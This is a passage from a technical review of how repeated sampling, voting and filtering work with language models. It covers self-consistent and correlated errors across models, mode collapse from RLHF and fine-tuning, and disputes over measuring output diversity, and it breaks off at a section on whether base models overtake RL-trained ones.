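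Althoubi had no more success giving extra weight to confident samples in the vote. Seven methods, tried on eight models and five benchmarks, never significantly beat an ordinary vote after correction for the number of tests. These results suggest that a model's confidence is a poor substitute for a user who can recognise a good answer, though they don't rule out every way of using confidence.

### Errors that appear in every sample

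Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and fifteen further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

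Self-consistent errors are hard to catch by looking for disagreement between samples. One common method, semantic entropy, measures how much the samples vary in meaning. Tan and colleagues scored detection methods by how often they rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored higher on both, at 0.92 and 0.79, but it was also worse at detecting self-consistent errors.

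Filtering could still work after fifteen matching errors, because fifteen samples are too few to rule out a small success rate and the low temperature makes a rare right answer rarer. Suppose a model answers with one token and, at temperature 1, gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.012, and there is an 83% chance that all fifteen samples repeat the error. At temperature 1, a set of 29 samples has a 95% chance of including the right answer.

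Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a larger model, GPT-4.1, often repeated the same wrong answer. This single-author preprint analyses 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. High agreement raised the share of correct majority answers only slightly, from 48% across all runs to 52%.

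Participants wrote their own prompts, and the errors often persisted across different wordings. For 28% of the questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of the samples correct. But the average question had only two or three testers, and nobody recorded the exact version of the model. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but were no more accurate.

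Some of this repetition may come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them in a separate test, the most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make a consistently correct model look consistently wrong.

Models repeat open-ended answers less often. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, an average of 46% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, compared with 89% on GPQA-Diamond, although the model did much worse on AIME. Althoubi's collision index was also lowest on AIME. These two studies, and those of Bahuguna and of Tan and colleagues, didn't test programs or long plans, where two outputs can contain the same mistake without matching word for word, so their repetition rates can't simply be carried over to such tasks.

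### Tasks with no correct sample

A perfect filter fails only when every sample is wrong. Althoubi's share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct is much broader, because it includes problems with up to three correct samples out of eight. Subtracting the problems with one to three correct samples would leave those with none, but Althoubi gives the share with one to three only as a range across models, so the result is a rough estimate. For Qwen3-8B, an estimated 13% to 16% of problems had no correct answer in eight samples with reasoning off, and 4% to 9% had none with it on. Reasoning made the errors more repetitive but probably left fewer problems on which a perfect filter would fail.

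Bahuguna's data include a second set with more samples per question, 64 from Qwen2.5-7B. On 10 of the 198 questions, all 64 answers were wrong. Random guessing among four options would miss 64 times in a row about once in 100 million tries, so the model strongly favoured a wrong option on those ten questions, unless the answer key was wrong. The other 188 questions provide little evidence about the value of filtering, because someone who could recognise the right option would simply check all four.

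Open mathematical problems are a better test, because a model is very unlikely to guess a full proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The checker rejects nearly all false proofs, but a model may also find a correct argument and get no credit because it fails to translate the argument into Lean.

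In the main run, five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. A model could test and revise its proof during an attempt, up to a limit of $300 and 72 hours. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other four models solved none.

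Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, including the main run, Astra solved five conjectures. It solved one in all six attempts and another in all four. Success on the other three depended more on chance or a larger budget, with Astra solving them in two of four, one of three and one of three attempts. On the remaining 63, Astra failed all 172 attempts.

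This looks like the uneven spread of difficulty described earlier, with a few tasks the model solves every time and many it never solves. But the rise from two to five is poor evidence that repeated sampling helps. Every successful attempt on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so the larger budgets may explain the whole increase. Epoch AI's announcement also doesn't show whether the failed attempts made the same mistake or different ones.

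The failures also don't show that Astra could never solve the other 63 conjectures. It made fewer than three attempts at each on average, and with a 30% chance of success per attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. A hundred attempts at a single conjecture could cost over $110,000, since the 192 attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $1,100 each.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. People or other AI systems had therefore solved at least 12 of the conjectures on which Astra had failed every attempt, though this doesn't tell us how many more attempts Astra would have needed.

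## Do different models make the same mistakes?

When one model fails every attempt at a task, the user can try another, but this helps little if both models fail on the same tasks.

Most research measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. As with samples from one model, this matters mainly for voting, while filtering depends on how often every model fails on the same question.

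### How often two wrong models agree

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an early study of this question, compares the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro. For each pair of models, Bradley took the questions both got wrong and compared the number of matching answers with the number expected if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Every pair matched more often than chance predicts, by a median of 13 standard deviations. On 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions, all 37 models were marked wrong. At least 36 models chose the same option on seven of those questions, but six of the seven had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option.

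*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, using results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

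Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points to agreement on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often than two average ones.

As in Althoubi's comparison, the questions may explain some of the effect of accuracy. Accurate models may make most of their remaining errors on questions with one very tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the chance baseline treats all wrong options as equally tempting.

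Shared errors also make a second model less useful as a checker. Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

### What nine votes are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the nine votes an effective sample size of 2.2 independent votes. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the vote by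 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. At least one model was therefore right on 94.9% of pairs. If nine people guessed at random among the three labels, at least one would be right on 97.4% of pairs (1 − (2/3)^9). Each model was right about twice as often as a random guesser, but the models' errors overlapped so much that they left more pairs without a correct answer from anyone. The labels on some of the 51 pairs may be disputable, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed.

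In theory, correlation between models should hurt voting more than filtering, as it does with samples from one model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. Each model has a normally distributed score and errs when the score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. If each model has error rate e, the error rate of a vote among more and more models approaches

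Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With e = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters would be wrong 17% of the time. But under the same assumptions, the chance that every model is wrong approaches zero as the number of models grows. A perfect filter would have no error floor, unless some questions defeat every model.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

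In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Shared mistakes are bad for voting because several weaker models can outvote a stronger one by choosing the same wrong answer. But someone who can recognise the right answer will often have only two to check, the correct one and a popular wrong one.

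However, the 98.4% is about what random guessing would produce. Fifteen random guesses among four options include the right one with probability 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%. Guessing would leave about four of the 305 questions without a correct answer, and the models left five.

The 29 questions that Gemini got wrong are more informative. On 24 of them, at least one of the other 14 models was right, but 14 random guessers would have produced at least one right answer on about 28. So those 24 questions aren't good evidence that the other models knew things Gemini didn't. The five questions that every model got wrong aren't clear evidence of ignorance either, since one depended on a document missing from the prompt and Manrique and colleagues judged another ambiguous.

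Other tests show similar gaps between a vote and the best available answer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images, and part of *Wavering Oracles* (2026) compares three locally run models.

| Test | Models | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
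| Questions about images (*Hidden Clones*) | 17 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |
| Locally run models (*Wavering Oracles*) | 3 | 78.8% | 73.7% | 90.3% |

Five of the 17 image models belonged to one family, and their shared errors sometimes outvoted a correct answer from the best model. In *Wavering Oracles*, a selector trained to choose among the three models' answers reached 79.7%, less than one point above the best of the three. Closing most of the gap between the best model and perfect selection would therefore require a better way to recognise right answers.

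### Tasks that are hard to guess

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 GPQA-Diamond questions with and without the answer options. Each question had at least one model that answered it correctly with the options, but every model failed on the same ten questions (12.7%) without them. The best model's accuracy also fell, from 91% to 77%, so the others still added about ten percentage points to the share of questions that at least one model got right. Five language models graded the answers given without options, and some of their grades may be wrong.

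The gain was similar on 63 hard programming problems, where the best of 18 models solved 82.5% and 92.1% were solved by at least one model. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, the best of 67 models scored 83.6%, and at least one model gave a correct answer on 94.8% of the problems. The maths figures look doubtful because Qwen3-8B, a small model, averaged 94.8% on the same benchmark in Althoubi's experiment. Chen's automatic grading probably rejected some correct answers.

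Chen's main finding is that all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of the maths problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted by a statistical model with normally distributed, correlated scores. Chen attributes the excess to a core of problems that no model can solve. Such a core would also limit how far filtering can reduce errors, but faulty grading could produce the same excess.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't reveal how often all of them fail. A small example shows why. Suppose models A, B and C each fail two of four tasks:

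| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: models that fail | A, B, C | A | B | C |
| Case 2: models that fail | A, B | A, C | B, C | none |

In both cases, any two models fail together on exactly one task, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three models together solve 75% of the tasks in the first case and all of them in the second. To find out how many tasks a group of models can solve, one has to count the tasks that they all fail.

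*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares models' results on longer programming tasks. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each completed 43 of 61 tasks. Any two of them had different outcomes on 6 to 14 tasks. Because their totals are equal, each model in a pair completed half of the tasks on which they differed, so adding a second model to the first would gain three to seven tasks. Between them, the four completed 51 tasks, and the other eight models in the test added only one more.

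Each model had one run per task, so some of this gain may come from having a second attempt rather than a second model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) helps separate the two effects. It covers 290 maths problems whose answers, typically large integers or complicated expressions, are nearly impossible to guess. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs, but the last 16 runs solved only four problems that the first 16 had not. Another 95 runs, mostly with other models, solved 31 more problems and brought the total to 57%.

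ChatGPT Agent was the only system to solve 14 of those 31 problems, and the only one with web search. Epoch AI thinks search is the likely reason, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The other models mostly solved the same problems as each other, regardless of developer.

### Choosing a second model

A user would like to know in advance which model is likely to fail on different tasks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of two models compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

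(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two texts compress to 100 bytes each and to 120 when joined, they share most of their patterns, and the distance is 0.2. If the joined text needs 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes in each response and used the result to remove the part of the distance due only to different characters.

They then compared these distances with shared errors on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs of models with more distant writing shared fewer errors on all ten, after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. The excess of shared errors over chance was about half as large for the most distant pairs as for the closest.

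This relationship is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The measure of shared errors counted only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often both failed the same task. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing distant models solves more tasks. Anyone with a few tasks of the relevant kind would probably learn more by running both models on them.

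Choosing one model carefully can reduce overlap more than mixing many indiscriminately. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compared the references that models suggest and found that an equal mix of eleven models from three companies removed 28% of the excess overlap, while the least repetitive model alone removed about 40%.

On tests whose answers are harder to guess, a whole pool of models typically solved about ten percentage points more than its best member did in one attempt. The benefit on a particular task can be much larger than that average. If the user's model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, another hundred attempts have about a 10% chance of success. A hundred attempts with a second model that solves it once in 50 have an 87% chance.

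The user won't know these rates, so dividing the attempts between the models may be sensible. If only one of the two models can solve the task, again with a 1 in 50 chance per attempt, giving it 50 attempts instead of 100 reduces the chance of success from 87% to 64%. That is a fairly modest reduction in exchange for protection against choosing the wrong model.

A second model is most promising when it is stronger or has access to something the first lacks. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison on a harder set of problems, GPT-5 Pro solved one problem that no other model had, and did so in both of its runs. A weaker model with the same tools is less promising. Over twenty runs, o4-mini solved a third of the 290 easier problems, but other systems had solved all but one of those.

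## Why do post-trained models give so few distinct outputs?

Most of the questions in the last two sections had one right answer. Many other requests have a huge number of acceptable answers, yet a post-trained model tends to give the same few. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and made the same pun each time.

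Researchers call this lack of variety mode collapse. The mode of a distribution is its most common value, and a model has collapsed when a few typical responses take up nearly all the probability. Sixty samples from such a model may include only one or two distinct candidates to choose from.

The earliest description of mode collapse in models trained with RLHF came from a writer known as janus in 2022, according to *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026). Kirk and colleagues (2023) then trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text and found that reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did, as Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*.

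In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a model can stand in for a varied group of people. In one of their tasks, 150 simulated people each named a colour for 199 words, twice per word. When real people do this, one person's two answers are usually closer to each other than to another person's answers. Random noise would make all the answers equally far apart, so this comparison separates real differences between people from inconsistency. No model matched human diversity, and models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than similar models without that training.

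### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known recent measurements of output diversity come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and picked 100 for their main test. More than 70 models each gave 50 answers to every request in the test. The researchers then used an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, and scored the similarity of pairs of answers from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

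In 79% of cases, the 50 responses that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a social media page.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they answered different requests, so they would naturally have little in common. Jiang and colleagues describe these pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

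For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. For example, one response might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Across responses from 43 of the original models, the median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted responses into ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves more than the shared request explains, but only by a factor of two or three, and a score of 0.8 doesn't show that two responses contain the same idea.

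Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had plotted responses to a request for a metaphor about time and described two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the metaphors, they found rivers in 90% of the responses from the 43 original models and weaving in only 3%. If anything, this suggests more repetition than two clusters would, but time was one of the most repetitive of the twelve topics they tried.

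In their own sample from 15 newer models, 85% of the responses that settled on one metaphor used a river. If every model had the same 15% chance of using something else, 19 samples would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing an alternative. But that 15% is an average over models, and some of them may almost never use anything but a river.

Nobody in this dispute has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but abandoned them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models' lack of variety may partly reflect how people write.

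### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh avoids similarity scores by asking models for a single word. The study gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", normally eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

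Models that avoid the most common answer often agree on the second most common one. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking for one word doesn't cause the agreement, since oak was just as dominant when models could answer at any length.

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using an older survey of American students. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. Still, this difference in procedure probably doesn't fully explain a gap as wide as the one for oak, which 31% of people named first.

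Reasoning made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models that let users turn it off. In Althoubi's experiment, wrong answers similarly became more repetitive when the model reasoned first.

### How small reward differences become large probability differences

One explanation for mode collapse lies in what reinforcement learning tries to maximise. RLHF usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, the goal is to find the probabilities π that maximise

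E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ gives the reference model's probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. That requires R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives the formula derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

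π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore the old ratio multiplied by exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and the reward is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. The table shows how B's probability changes as the penalty weakens.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing B |
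|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 10 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 447 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 66,000 |

B is nearly as good as A in every row, but the model almost never gives B when the penalty is weak. With no penalty, the optimum is to give A every time, however small its advantage. For this reason, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty only as a restraint on collapse.

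*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict this mostly because the paper defines collapse differently. The proof shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. B's probability is above zero in the last row of the table, but a user who draws a few hundred samples would almost never see it.

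If two answers earn the same reward, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one of them a hundred times less often than the other, it stays a hundred times rarer after training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weak KL penalties and equal rewards, both common in practice, tend to produce an optimal policy that concentrates on few answers. They attribute this to the objective, whichever training algorithm is used.

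A concentrated optimum can still be good for filtering. Suppose 90% of the reference model's samples are bad, 9% give a good answer A and 1% give another good answer B. Good answers earn a reward of 1, bad ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. After training, about 90% of samples are A, 10% are B and almost none are bad. If the bad samples contained many different mistakes, the outputs are now far less varied, but each sample is about ten times as likely to be B.

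Real training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, where each answer is either valid or invalid. The achievable models that give valid answers most often tend to repeat a few of them, and a weak penalty pushes training towards those models. B could then vanish even though its reward equals A's. This prediction is qualitative and gives no frequency for the effect.

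### Raters' preference for typical text

The formula shows how training magnifies differences in reward, but not where those differences come from when several answers are equally good. Zhang and colleagues propose that people prefer familiar text, because it is easier to read and fits what they expect. They write the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real merit, and α measures how much raters favour text that the base model finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

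π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, training raises each original probability to the power γ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 1/γ does the same to the probabilities of single tokens. If a typical answer starts at 90% and an unusual one at 10%, γ = 2 changes them to 98.8% and 1.2%. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the unusual answer rises from 29 to 245.

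*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this preference using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07 with two different base models.

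This is good evidence that likelihood and ratings are correlated, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so putting 0.57 into the formula wouldn't show how much a real model collapses.

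### Demonstrations and fixed formats

Much of the repetition appears during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. If the demonstrations are narrow, the model's outputs may be narrow too. Parikh gave the 96 one-word prompts to successive versions of three open models and counted how often they gave the most popular answer among the 105 models.

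| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning in all three. Part of this is because base models often fail to answer the question, but the variety of each model's own answers also fell most at this stage.

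Tests with one-word answers may understate how much the later training stages reduce variety, because preference training can change more in a long response. Kirk and colleagues found less variety after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and Murthy and colleagues generally found less after preference training, so which stage reduces variety most probably depends on the task.

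Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs could be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases.

A fixed format can also bring out repetition that isn't in the training examples. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand general examples. Thirty of them were metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]", and none used the topics or images tested later. The model still favoured one image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its answers for hope varied more. With a less common sentence pattern, it favoured similar images, but less strongly.

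### Preferences already in the base model

Fortier and colleagues conclude that a model's most common metaphors come from pre-training and that fine-tuning reveals or strengthens them. To test this, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of later samples, compared with only 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most common image. Models didn't adopt odd images based on food at all. A model trained on a description of time as a sandwich still compared time to a river in 48% of samples.

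Their claim that fine-tuning can't introduce a new favourite is too strong, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training examples. The experiment shows that fine-tuning strengthens existing preferences much more easily than it creates new ones.

Fortier and colleagues also measured the similarity of responses to Jiang's 100 requests and found that most requests already scored above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning. This evidence is weaker because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that responses with different ideas often score that high. The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show what that stage changed. In separate tests, however, Fortier and colleagues found that suitable prompts could make base models converge on favourite metaphors.

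Parikh's data support their main conclusion. For each category, Parikh took about six popular answers and checked which one the base model gave the highest probability. That answer was the overall favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left this percentage unchanged but gave the favourite a larger share of the probability.

The pattern was different for "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts at picking a word. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, but later training stages reduced its share to 2%. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain its initial rise.

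Later training affects how strongly a base model's preferences show. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model. v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, but v3.2, after further training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, did so in only 7. The answers from v3.2 were also among the most unusual of all 105 models.

### Diversity among good outputs

Counting every distinct output can make a bad model look creative. Random text is extremely varied, but a filter would throw all of it away. Shypula and colleagues therefore propose effective semantic diversity, which in its simplest form is

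(number of distinct valid outputs) / (number of samples).

They tested it on 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 samples per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the inputs, even if their code differed.

By this measure, every kind of post-training beat the base models. Reinforcement learning also clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, but DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning was too small to distinguish from chance. On 100 creative writing prompts, where a language model judged quality and similarity, both reinforcement learning and DPO beat supervised fine-tuning.

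When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, though, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Both results can hold. Suppose 4 of one model's 32 programs run, and all 4 behave differently, while another model produces 24 that run, with 12 different behaviours between them. Half of the second model's valid programs are duplicates, but it still produces three times as many distinct ones.

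These results show that a fall in overall variety can be harmless, but they don't show that preference training helps with a hard task. The programs only had to accept a certain kind of input, so "valid" is a much lower standard than "correct". Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise version of the measure, which counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model with half its programs valid would score about 0.5 even if all the valid ones behaved identically, so some of the reported gain may not be real variety.

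### Rare words and rhymes in a million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* that post-trained models can produce plenty of variety but seldom do. They had 16 open models write over 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and 17% of the poems by Mistral's Ministral models opened with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, in at least 9,817 different pairs.

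The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes in each model's poems, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers a larger share of the rhymes.

A bigger problem for someone drawing repeated samples is that each model wrote only about one poem for each of some 70,000 prompts. Much of the variety may therefore come from the prompts, and a user who sends one prompt a thousand times might see far less of it. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training removed any variety. It does show that the models still produce rare words and rhymes under some prompts, so they haven't lost them completely.

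### Wording, ideas and methods

Two outputs can differ in wording, in the idea they express or in the method they use to solve a problem, and a measure of one kind of variety can be misleading about another. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of the responses' spread in embedding space nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

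In the programming results, reinforcement learning made the code less varied in wording and structure, such as whether a program used a loop or recursion. But it increased the number of distinct valid behaviours, which depend on what the programs compute.

Filtering works best when outputs vary in whatever determines success. For an advertising slogan, that may be the wording. For a proof or software, it is more often the method, because rephrasing a proof doesn't repair a false step. Variety in method doesn't help if every method fails, and isn't needed if a single method works.

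The effect of mode collapse on a filter depends on whether the method the model favours works. Suppose a model uses a familiar method in 99% of samples and an unusual one in 1%, and only the unusual one can succeed, which it does half the time. Then p, the chance that one sample succeeds, is 0.5%, and a user needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. If training cuts the unusual method to 0.1% of samples, the user needs about 6,000. If instead only the familiar method could succeed, also half the time, five samples would be enough before and after training.

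## Do base models overtake reinforcement-trained models when many attempts are allowed?

Training can improve a model's first attempt but make it less likely to solve a problem within a thousand attempts, if the training makes a rare but successful method even rarer. This is a particular concern for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model whenever an automatic check accepts its answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR and found this reversal on many tests. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The number of attempts at which this happens is called the crossover.

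Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and that it often reduces the number of problems the model can solve at all. Other researchers dispute both claims. Someone who filters samples only needs to know whether the trained model or the earlier version is more likely to produce at least one good answer in the number of attempts they can make.

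### Maths, code and images

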